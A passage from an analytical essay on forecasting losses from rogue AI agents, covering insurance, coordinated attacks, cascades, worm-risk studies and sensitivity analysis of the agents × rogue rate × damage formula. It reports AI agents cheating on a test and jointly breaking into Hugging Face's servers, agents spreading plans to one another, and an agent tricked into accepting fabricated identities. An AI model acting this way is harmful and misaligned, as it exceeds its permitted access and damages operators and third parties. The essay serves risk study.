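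None of these totals is a good estimate of the real cost. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The cost of such work depends mostly on how far the attackers got, and much less on how many there were. Using the average cost of a data breach, $4.88 million, makes the estimate worse. That amount is at least conceivable for one break-in, but 700 break-ins would come to $3.4 billion.

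Testing the agents one at a time would probably have been misleading too. It would have recorded many attempts to cheat but few break-ins on this scale, because so many of the steps depended on another agent's discovery. The natural unit here is the campaign, a joint attack by any number of agents. The expected annual loss is then the expected number of campaigns a year times the average damage per campaign, with no exponent needed. But a single campaign gives very little evidence of how often to expect one.

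Insurers will also have to decide how many events a coordinated attack counts as. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article by the law firm Stewarts, points out that thousands of agent actions might be one event, several attacks or a series with a single cause. The count can determine whether a policy pays anything. For example, 700 agents might each cause $10,000 of damage, for a total of $7 million, under a policy with a $10,000 deductible and a $5 million limit, both per event. The insurer pays nothing if each agent's damage is a separate event, because the deductible absorbs all of it, but pays $5 million if the whole attack is one event.

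### Attackers who choose the target and the time

Nobody planned the attack on Hugging Face, but the fifth chapter of Nagaraj and Lee's monograph examines what changes when an attack is deliberate. The timing of an accident, such as a faulty update, is unrelated to how much harm it will do, so a modeller can treat the accident as a common shock with a fixed probability. Nagaraj and Lee argue that an intentional attacker chooses every quantity that the modeller had treated as given.

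Timing is the simplest example of how an attack can put more money at risk than a random error. Suppose a payroll agent can move $2,000 on each of the first 29 days of the month and $50,000 on the 30th, which is payday. An error on a random day puts an average of $3,600 at risk. An attacker who waits for payday can take $50,000, about 14 times as much. Attackers will also prefer the agents with the widest access, even if there are few of them.

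Attackers also respond to the size of the population. Imagine an attack that works on every agent running a particular model, costs $2 million to develop and earns $10 per agent. Against 100,000 agents it earns $1 million, so a criminal seeking profit wouldn't develop it. Against a million agents it earns $10 million. A rogue rate measured on the smaller population would include no such attacks, and multiplying it by a million agents would miss them. Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion about the worst years. Accidents alone put a floor under the loss per agent in those years, however many agents are added. If attackers' potential earnings grow with the number of agents while their costs stay the same, adding agents raises that floor. Those potential earnings are already large because three companies' models account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

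Deliberate attacks give operators a better reason than accidents do to use several models. Splitting the million agents among ten unrelated models left the expected loss from accidental defects unchanged, but it would reduce what an attacker could gain from any one model to $1 million, less than the attack costs. The protection disappears if the same attack works on several models, if better AI tools make attacks cheap to develop, or if the attacker wants to cause damage and doesn't care about profit.

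Better detection can increase losses. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, an attacker with limited effort shifts it from harms that the defender can catch and reverse to harms that nobody can undo. Suppose an extortionist makes 100 successful attacks a year, each diverting a payment at a net cost of $10,000. If new monitoring makes payments too hard to divert, and each attack destroys data worth $40,000 instead, the yearly loss rises from $1 million to $4 million. A forecast that changed only the detection rate would have shown a fall. Removing the agents' ability to delete the data would prevent this increase. In Nagaraj and Lee's final chapter, where attackers and defenders both improve over time, that restriction keeps working however capable the attackers become, while detection has to improve just to stay as effective as before.

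Companies may still spend too little on prevention. If a safeguard costs an operator $15,000 a year and saves it $10,000, the operator has no financial reason to buy it, even if it would save other companies a further $20,000. Nagaraj and Lee find that this gap in incentives grows with the number of others that a compromised agent can affect, which they regard as an argument for regulation. Insurance may not close the gap, since Trout and colleagues expect that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse of AI, as they have with cyberattacks.

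### Losses beyond the first victim

An attack can keep costing money after the agents have stopped. Stewarts mentions that the victim's customers and suppliers may lose data, production time or business. Mohanty extends this idea with a framework in which harm from agents can spread across five levels. The last column of the table compares the levels with a damage figure based on the operator's own costs.

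| Level | Examples of harm | Part of the operator's costs? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | exposed personal data, stolen money | only if the operator pays compensation |
| Organisational | disrupted operations, lost trade secrets | yes, for the operator's own losses |
| National | attacks on critical infrastructure | mostly not |
| Societal | loss of trust, lost jobs | no |
| Geopolitical | cyberwarfare, cross-border disputes | no |

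Harm doesn't have to pass through the levels in order. In Mohanty's main example, a retail bank uses one agent to verify new customers, a second to approve credit and a third to transfer money. A foreign attacker tricks the first agent into accepting fabricated identities. The second relies on that verification and grants credit, and the third sends the money abroad before anyone notices. The attacker also steals customers' identity data. A flaw in one workflow therefore leads to a loss for the bank, a privacy problem for its customers and a cross-border crime.

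The example is hard to count per agent because only one of the three agents fell for the trick, while the other two followed their rules and did most of the financial damage. A forecaster could record one rogue agent or three. Estimating losses separately at each level can also count the same loss twice, for example when a customer loses $1,000 and the bank refunds it.

A cascade may not need any rogue agents. The essay in Schneier on Security opens with a fictional disaster in 2028. A minor bug takes down a major internet provider, and companies' agents automatically rent servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for a cyberattack and lock customers out. Companies switch to their own servers, the extra demand for electricity leads the power utilities' agents to impose blackouts, and trading agents add to the panic. Every agent does what its operator wants, so the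 rogue rate is zero. A formula that multiplies by that rate gives an expected loss of zero and so leaves out this kind of damage.

The largest dollar estimate of knock-on losses comes from Trout and colleagues, who think a $100 billion disaster could, in the worst case, reduce US GDP by several trillion dollars over five years. They suggest four ways this could happen: insurers abruptly withdraw cover for AI, companies stop adopting it, regulators react harshly, and investors pull their money out. Their precedent is the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The loss of cover halted big construction projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, puts the insured losses that led to that collapse at more than $40 billion. One precedent is weak support for an estimate in the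 trillions, particularly because the effect of losing insurance is hard to separate from that of the attacks.

Trout and colleagues set out the working behind a smaller figure in more detail. They estimate that poor insurance could cost the US $200 billion of GDP over a decade by slowing the adoption of AI, even without a disaster:

- They take US GDP as $30 trillion and assume that it grows by 2% a year without AI, which gives about $36.6 trillion after ten years.
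- They add the International Monetary Fund's estimate that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4%, which is a gain of about $2 trillion.
- They lower the fund's score for how well prepared the US is for AI, and assume that the gain shrinks in proportion.

The $200 billion is about a tenth of the gain. Trout and colleagues didn't have the fund's full model, so they approximated the last step. The figure also measures growth that never happens rather than damage that an agent does.

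If "several trillion" means $3 trillion, the wider loss is 30 times the direct damage. That multiplier applies only to disasters large enough to make insurers abandon a market. A thousand scattered losses of $10,000 won't do that, so the multiplier doesn't turn the running example's $10 million into $300 million. Adding GDP and damage together can also mislead, because they measure different things. Rebuilding a wrecked data centre, for example, counts towards GDP.

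Rosanes describes the $100 billion figure as a risk scenario, not a forecast. Including it in an expected loss would require estimating its probability. A $3 trillion loss contributes $3 billion a year at an annual probability of 0.1%, and $30 billion at 1%.

The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). The company gains if businesses worry about uninsured agents. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry consider the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. An AIUC co-founder responded that legal liability had held back the use of AI at larger companies. The long list of contributors includes researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, but only the lead author takes responsibility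 for every claim, so the list is weaker support than it looks. The scenario could still be right, but these are good reasons to look for estimates from people with less at stake.

### Estimating an attack without counting agents

John Halstead and Luca Righetti, two of the researchers behind GovAI's estimate of global cybercrime, offer one in a peer-reviewed study of a single kind of disaster. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, ask how much damage people could do if AI helped them write worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. They consider only worms that encrypt, erase or corrupt data. Since a worm spreads by itself, the number of AI agents that helped to write it says almost nothing about how many computers it will reach. Halstead and Righetti therefore break the risk down differently:

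- **Capability:** how many people or groups could build such a worm?
- **Willingness:** how likely are those who could to release one?
- **Damage:** how much would it cost?

This calculation is still multiplication, but it counts attackers and uses the damage from a whole attack. In an invented example, 1% of 1,000 moderately skilled hackers can build a worm, each of those ten has a 0.1% chance of releasing one in a year, and the first worm does $10 billion of damage. The chance that at least one of them releases a worm is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, so the expected damage from the first worm is about $100 million a year. If AI raises the capable share to 25%, there are 250 such hackers, the chance rises to 22% and the expected damage rises to $2.2 billion.

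Past attacks give the real estimates some support. Halstead and Righetti put the damage from two 2017 worms at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. Both worms used attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked by a group called the Shadow Brokers, and both appeared within two months of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that the main obstacle is getting what they call an elite exploit, a way into widely used software that gives an attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Many people seem willing to release worms once they can, since individual hackers did so regularly between 1998 and 2005, before security improved.

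The two worms could also have been far worse. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to confine the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion each.

A later pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, polled cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). Between 17 and 21 people answered each round. The survey compared a baseline in which AI stopped improving with a scenario in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. By default, the scenario assumed that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

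| Estimate | Effect of the scenario |
|---|---|
| Expected damage from the first major worm (risk model) | $1 billion to $10 billion a year higher |
| Probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 (median answer) | roughly tripled |
| Total expected damage from such worms in 2026 (median answer) | two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

The first row comes from the breakdown into capability, willingness and damage. The other two come from asking people directly about the overall risk, in case the breakdown had left something out. The total may be larger partly because it includes every worm in the year, not just the first.

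The answers imply that even the baseline was at least a few billion dollars a year. Damage from WannaCry and NotPetya averaged about $1.2 billion a year over the nine years from 2017 to 2025. The respondents may have been too pessimistic, or may have allowed for a disaster that hasn't happened yet. A 2% yearly chance of a $100 billion worm would add $2 billion a year to the expected damage, and nine years could easily pass without one.

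Halstead and Righetti ask readers to treat the results as orders of magnitude. The median experts and superforecasters broadly agreed with them on the size of the risk, but individuals disagreed widely about how willing governments are to launch worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. The results also assume that the scenario happens. If its probability were 20%, a $5 billion increase in yearly damage would add $1 billion to the expected loss. The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. They answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative.

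Most respondents thought precautions would help. The median expert and the median superforecaster both expected less risk if the company kept the model on its own servers with safeguards, or if defenders had four months to use it before everyone else, but they disagreed about the size of the reduction.

The study covers people who misuse AI, so its billions in losses belong in a total for rogue agents only if that total also covers misuse. Its method would still suit an attack like the one on Hugging Face. This would require estimates of how many groups of agents could mount such an attack, how likely each is to try, and how much a whole attack would cost.

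### What experts' odds of a catastrophe can add

In the MIT and Queensland survey, 272 AI experts estimated the odds of catastrophe, but the survey did not model how it would happen. CFO Dive reports that, even with practical precautions, the experts saw a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 in five areas: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Across 24 areas of risk, they put the chance above 5%.

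Such odds can provide a minimum expected loss. If every catastrophe in an area cost at least $100 billion, a 10% chance of one would mean an expected loss of at least $10 billion for the whole period to 2030. But an outcome could also count as a catastrophe by causing a million deaths, which the $100 billion figure doesn't measure.

The probabilities for the 24 areas can't be added together, because a 5% chance of catastrophe in each would sum to 120%. If the areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. They aren't independent, because one large cyberattack could count in several areas at once, which would lower the figure. Some areas, such as unemployment, also have little to do with agents going rogue. The survey is therefore more useful as evidence that experts take very large losses seriously than as a source of numbers for the formula.

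### Why many estimates leave these losses out

The most obvious obstacle to estimating losses from coordinated attacks is that nobody knows their base rate. One campaign against one company can't show how often to expect another, and older data quickly become less useful. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so a model fitted to past claims will always lag behind what agents can do. Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is fitting their models to real deployments.

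Data on how losses occur together are even scarcer. Estimating an exponent like the invented 1.5 would require records of which agents acted together, what each contributed and what the whole attack cost. Insurers would normally collect such records, but over 90% of their exposure to AI agents comes from policies that neither include nor exclude AI, according to Trout and colleagues. An insurer may therefore pay for damage without recording that an agent caused it. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, lists unequal information as one of the main obstacles to insuring generative AI, along with high average losses and excessive maximum losses.

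Simplicity is also a reasonable motive for using only three inputs, since anyone can check them and replace the ones they doubt. Adding an exponent, a reproduction number, an attacker's budget and an economic multiplier would give the model more unknowns than there are incidents to estimate them from. Halstead and Righetti accept that their inputs are fragmentary but argue that an explicit estimate, even a deeply uncertain one, usefully supplements judgement and is better than intuition alone.

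Estimates also leave out these wider losses for commercial reasons. Schneier on Security observes that most reports on the risks of agents come from consultancies and cloud companies, whose customers will pay to protect themselves but not everyone else. The MIT and Queensland researchers similarly describe computing and cloud infrastructure providers as largely insulated from many of the risks, which gives them less reason to measure losses that fall on others.

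These are good reasons not to put a precise number on coordinated attacks and knock-on losses. But a formula that omits them gives the same result as one that sets them to zero.

### Is the product at least a lower bound?

A forecaster might reply that all the omitted effects add to the loss, so the true figure must be at least $10 million a year. That follows only if the three inputs are right. Suppose that the rogue rate is a times too high, the damage figure is b times too high, and the omitted effects multiply the loss by m. Then

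true expected loss = product × m / (a × b)

The product is a lower bound only if m is at least as large as a × b.

Either input can easily be too high. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate of compromise could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Suppose the 0.1% in the running example came from a stripped-down test and was 100 times too high. The true expected loss would then be only $300,000, even if omitted effects tripled the loss.

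The damage figure can be just as far off. The average data breach costs about 200 times what Xu and colleagues assume for a coding failure. A forecaster who used the breach cost where the coding-failure cost was correct would overestimate losses, unless effects left out of the estimate raised actual losses at least 200-fold.

Some of the omitted effects reduce the loss, so m may be less than 1. When several agents attack the same target, its value may be lost only once. An operator may shut down all its agents after the first few incidents. An estimate of the additional loss from using agents must also subtract the losses from mistakes that staff would have made in their place.

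An estimate is easier to defend as a lower bound if the forecaster deliberately chooses low inputs. For the million agents, a rogue rate of 0.02% from ordinary work and damage of $2,000 per incident would give 200 incidents and an expected loss of $400,000 a year. If both inputs were at the low end, and the omitted effects didn't reduce the loss overall, $400,000 would be a fair lower bound. But it wouldn't show how far the true loss exceeds that amount, and the omitted losses matter most in determining the gap.

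## How much each assumption changes the total

Doubling the number of agents, the rogue rate, or the damage per incident doubles the expected loss. The input that matters most is therefore the one whose estimate could be off by the largest factor.

A safeguard likewise lowers the expected loss by the same proportion as it cuts a factor. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, apply a similar calculation to the 2012 failure of Knight Capital's trading software, which they say cost $440 million. They multiply a 0.98 chance of failure, a 0.9 chance that the failure does harm, and a maximum exposure of $500 million. Better oversight that cut the 0.9 to 0.15 would lower the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing that cut the 0.98 to 0.1 would lower it to $45 million. Testing lowers the loss more only because they assume it cuts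 its factor almost tenfold, while oversight cuts its own sixfold. The 0.98 is also poorly supported, because they worked backwards from the loss to get it, and one failure can't show that failure was nearly certain.

When inputs are multiplied together, raising several at once increases the total by more than the sum of the separate increases. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines AI-enabled harm from cyberattacks as attack volume times success probability times harm per success, minus the same product without AI. If AI doubled all three factors, total harm would be 700% higher than without AI. Doubling each factor alone would raise harm by 100%, so the three separate increases would sum to 300% and leave more than half of the rise unexplained. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, each doubling accounts for a third of the rise.

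### Combining three uncertain inputs

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that their best guesses are within a factor of 3 for the number of agents, 30 for the rogue rate, and 10 for the damage. These ranges are invented, but the rogue rate has the widest because measured rates differ so much between tests.

| Input | Low end | Best guess | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 333,000 | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
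| Rogue rate per year | 0.0033% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Damage per incident | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The ranges describe how little the forecaster knows about the true averages. Good and bad luck in a particular year comes on top.

Multiplying the low ends of the three ranges gives $11,000, and multiplying the high ends gives $9 billion. That range is too wide for 90% confidence, because all three guesses would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high ends is 1 in 8,000.

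The correct range is easy to calculate if each input is also lognormal. The logarithm of the total is then the sum of three independent logarithms, and their variances add:

- In powers of ten, a factor of 3 is 0.48, a factor of 30 is 1.48 and a factor of 10 is 1.
- Their squares are 0.23, 2.18 and 1.00, which add up to 3.41.
- The square root of 3.41 is 1.85, and 10 to the power of 1.85 is about 70.

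The total is uncertain by a factor of about 70 in each direction, from $0.14 million to $700 million a year. The widths can be used in place of standard deviations in this calculation because a 90% range always extends 1.645 standard deviations either way.

The rogue rate accounts for 2.18 of the 3.41 in summed squares, or 64% of the variance on the log scale. Damage accounts for 29% and the number of agents for 7%. The number of agents could be wrong by a factor of 3 but adds little to the total uncertainty, because squaring gives the widest range disproportionate weight.

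When inputs don't follow such convenient curves, a computer can draw a random value for each one, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies this technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, to ranges supplied by experts.

### Why three best guesses don't give the expected loss

The $10 million estimate is the median of this range, so the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The expected loss is the mean, which is much higher because the estimate can be too low by far more than it can be too high. It would be $690 million too low if the true figure were 70 times larger, but less than $10 million too high if the true figure were 70 times smaller.

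As with the earlier lognormal damage figures, the mean is the median times e^(σ²/2). Here σ is the natural logarithm of 70 divided by 1.645, or about 2.58, so the mean is about 28 times the median and the expected loss is $282 million a year. Multiplying the means of the three inputs (1.25 million agents × 0.85% × $26,600) gives the same answer.

The mean loss is $282 million, but there is only about a 10% chance that the true figure is higher than that. The 5% of cases above $700 million contribute 83% of the mean, so it depends on the shape of the curve far from the best guess, where nobody has data. For example, a lognormal curve for the rogue rate allows impossible values above 100%, and capping the rate at 100% lowers the expected loss to about $268 million. When Halstead and Righetti replaced lognormal curves with ones that stay between 0 and 100%, their median estimates of worm damage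 typically changed by less than 20%.

A more confident forecaster will report a lower expected loss, even with the same best guesses. If the range for the rogue rate were a factor of 10 instead of 30, the expected loss would fall from $282 million to $89 million. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows a similar effect. It models nine kinds of attack, and in two of them expected damage fell when attackers had help from current AI. This was partly because the language models used in place of experts gave narrower, more symmetric ranges for attacks with AI than the researchers had used for attacks without it.

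"Best guess" can also mean the single most likely value, which is what experts tend to report, according to the same study. For a lopsided curve, the most likely value is below the median. In the standing example, the most likely values would be about 640,000 agents, a rogue rate of 0.0014% and damage of $1,400. Multiplying them gives an expected loss of about $12,500. A forecaster should therefore ask experts for a range as well as a best guess, and find out which kind of best guess they gave.

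Errors in the inputs may also be related. A forecaster who counts every minor overstep as an incident will estimate a high rogue rate and low damage per incident, so the errors partly cancel. If the logarithms of these two inputs have a correlation of −0.5, the total is uncertain by a factor of 25 and the expected loss is $66 million. A forecaster who has underestimated attackers may set both inputs too low. If the correlation is +0.5, the total is uncertain by a factor of about 160 and the expected loss is $1.2 billion.

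### Testing one input at a time

Many reports show sensitivity with a bar chart. The analyst moves one input from its low end to its high end, holds the others at their best guesses, and draws a bar for the resulting range. In the standing example, the bars would be:

- rogue rate: $0.33 million to $300 million
- damage per incident: $1 million to $100 million
- number of agents: $3.3 million to $30 million

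The chart ranks the inputs correctly, but each bar shows the effect of changing only one input, so even the longest bar is shorter than the true range of $0.14 million to $700 million.

*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) uses geometry to show that changing one input at a time can miss many combinations. If every combination of three inputs is a point in a cube, changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the largest sphere that fits inside, which fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25% of the space. Saltelli and colleagues consider the method perfunctory unless the model is known to be linear. The ranking above is right because the three-factor product is linear after taking logarithms.

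When plans spread between agents, the chart can badly understate the combined effect of two changes because it shows each one separately. Suppose each rogue agent contacts six others and 5% of them adopt its plan, so R0 is 0.3 and the 1,000 seeds lead to an expected loss of $14 million. Doubling either the number of contacts or the chance of adoption raises R0 to 0.6 and the loss to $25 million. Doubling both raises R0 to 1.2, which starts a large outbreak and raises the loss to about $3.2 billion.

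Variance-based methods, often named after Ilya Sobol, vary all the inputs together. The basic index for an input is the share of the total's variance that would disappear, on average, if one knew that input exactly. A second index adds the variance that the input produces in combination with other inputs.

| Input | Alone, log scale | Alone, in dollars | With combinations, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
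| Rogue rate | 64% | 9% | 99% |
| Damage per incident | 29% | 0.8% | 86% |
| Number of agents | 7% | 0.1% | 36% |

In dollars, the three inputs separately explain only about 10% of the variance. The other 90% comes from cases where two or three of them are far from their averages at once, and the last column includes each such case under every input involved. The inputs rank in the same order on both scales, but the log scale is easier to read, and a few enormous totals don't dominate it.

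Saltelli and colleagues suspect that analysts sometimes avoid these methods because the results are embarrassing. A range that reflects the full uncertainty may be too wide to support any decision, which tempts people to narrow the input ranges until the result looks useful. If an estimated loss from AI agents has a tight range, the input ranges are worth checking first.

### Sensitivity in a published AI risk model

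The models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The researchers fixed each factor in turn and compared the resulting distribution of the total with the full distribution. All four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

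They also used the log-scale method, which gives each doubling an equal share, to work out which factors accounted for the change in damage when attackers gained AI. The factors varied by type of attack, but the number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor.

This differs from the standing example, where the rogue rate dominates, but the evidence is limited. Nine human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine models, and a language model playing five invented experts supplied the rest. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. The simulated experts disagreed less overall, so the even split may be partly a result of using them. The researchers call their results illustrative and recommend modelling extreme damage separately, because people find it hard to allow for rare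 catastrophes when they estimate an average.

### Changing the structure

So far, only the formula's inputs have varied. The next table keeps those inputs at their best guesses, and each row changes one assumption about how the agents behave. The last column is the expected shortfall.

| Assumption | Mean yearly loss | Average of the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent agents | $10 million | $10.8 million |
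| Unequal groups | $49 million | $54 million |
| Common shock | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Spread with R0 = 0.9 | $95 million | about $120 million |
| Joint action | $316 million | $357 million |

The rows reuse earlier examples: the proportions of the two-group population, in which the riskier agents have broader access; the single shared defect; 1,000 seeds; and damage that grows as k^1.5 when all rogue agents attack together.

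Each of these changes moves the mean by less than a factor of 70, so uncertainty about the inputs is the bigger problem when estimating an average loss. The common shock has the largest effect on losses in the worst years. Structural changes can also compound. Unequal groups and an R0 of 0.9 together would raise the mean to about $460 million if spread left the mix of rogue agents unchanged.

The $1 billion for the common shock needs the most caution because it depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If there is no defensible distribution of losses, Srivastava would replace that figure with a stress scenario, as would Nagaraj and Lee.

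R0 differs from the other inputs because its elasticity isn't fixed. Spread multiplies the loss by 1 / (1 − R0), and the elasticity follows from two steps:

- The logarithm of the multiplier is −ln(1 − R0).
- Its rate of change with respect to ln(R0) is R0 / (1 − R0).

The elasticity is therefore about 0.1 at an R0 of 0.1, 1 at 0.5, and 9 at 0.9. Raising R0 by 1% from 0.9 increases the loss by 9.9% rather than 9%, because the elasticity grows as R0 rises. If the population is limited to a million, the elasticity at 0.9 is closer to 8.

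Small errors in R0 can therefore matter more than large errors elsewhere. If the estimate of 0.9 could be off by 10% in either direction, the expected loss could be anywhere from $52 million to $355 million. The same 10% error in the rogue rate would change the loss by 10%, and at an R0 of 0.1, a 10% error in R0 would change it by only about 1%. An operator needs only a rough measurement of R0 to see whether it is near 1, and so whether a precise measurement is worth paying for.

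### Arithmetic or direct judgement

Some critics doubt that this arithmetic is worth doing. They would instead show experts everything known about an AI system and ask how much damage to expect in a year. They argue that multiplying fixed estimates leaves out reactions that could change the total by a large factor. If an attack pays well, more criminals will try it. If losses mount, defenders will spend more and governments may intervene. Experts can allow for these reactions when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate the success rate of a single step. The critics also aren't reassured when experts agree on narrow questions, because experts who agree on every input but not on the total must disagree about the model.

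Supporters of explicit models reply that narrow questions are easier to reason about, and that experts who give different totals may be imagining different events. A reader who disputes the rogue rate in an explicit model can also replace it and recalculate, which isn't possible with a direct estimate of $50 million. The supporters accept that their models ignore many reactions, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* lists its thin treatment of cyber defenders among its limitations.

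Halstead and Righetti tried both approaches in their study of computer worms, and neither was clearly better. When they multiplied estimates together, the 90% ranges spanned one to two orders of magnitude. When they asked for the probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage, the answers implied expected losses of $2.4 billion a year for the median cybersecurity expert and $1 billion for the median superforecaster, roughly in line with past losses. But when they asked people to spread probabilities over different amounts of total damage, the median results were about $15 billion and $10 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti consider these figures implausible because they are about ten times what past attacks suggest.

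Very small probabilities may be part of the reason. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds about $1 billion to $9.5 billion a year to the expected loss. Few people can tell a 0.095% probability from a 0.01% one, and the direct method is as sensitive to that difference as any formula.

Experiments on simpler questions support breaking problems up. In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026), small groups estimated general-knowledge quantities in online chatrooms. Groups told to split the problem into parts did better than groups told to combine their first guesses. In an earlier study that gave no such instructions, groups that split problems up also made smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20. Halstead and Righetti cite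 a similar experiment, *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* (Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski, 2024), as evidence that decomposition can improve accuracy. These results don't answer the critics' main complaint, because the parts of a general-knowledge question don't react to one another as attackers and defenders do.

For rogue agents, multiplying the inputs seems a better starting point than estimating the total directly, because researchers can measure the inputs and nobody has enough experience of the total to judge it. A direct estimate is still a useful check, as long as both figures are the same kind of average. With the ranges used here, an expert's expected loss of $280 million is consistent with the $10 million in the standing example, because the two figures are different kinds of average.

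### The most useful measurement

The variance shares show which input to measure first. The next table gives the 90% range that would remain after learning more about one of the inputs.

| What the forecaster learns | Remaining uncertainty, either way |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | factor of 70 |
| The exact number of agents | factor of 61 |
| The exact average damage | factor of 36 |
| The rogue rate to within a factor of 10 | factor of 31 |
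| The exact rogue rate | factor of 13 |

A rough measurement of the rogue rate would therefore improve the estimate more than knowing the damage exactly, and an exact count of agents would barely improve it.

At the standing example's rate, a sample of 10,000 agents doing ordinary work for a year would produce about ten incidents. If those incidents were independent, they would be enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about 1.8 with 90% confidence, which would reduce the uncertainty in the total from a factor of 70 to about 14. Making the sample representative would be the difficult part. Reviewers would have to choose agents at random from real deployments, with their normal safeguards and permissions, and check how many incidents the review had missed. They should also record what each incident cost, although ten incidents would be too few to learn much about the rare, very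 expensive ones. A single year would also probably miss a common shock, which needs a separate estimate.

If such a study found a rate of 0.1%, the best guess would stay at $10 million, but the expected loss would fall from $282 million to about $36 million, because the study would have ruled out the worst possibilities. If it found 1%, the expected loss would rise to about $335 million.
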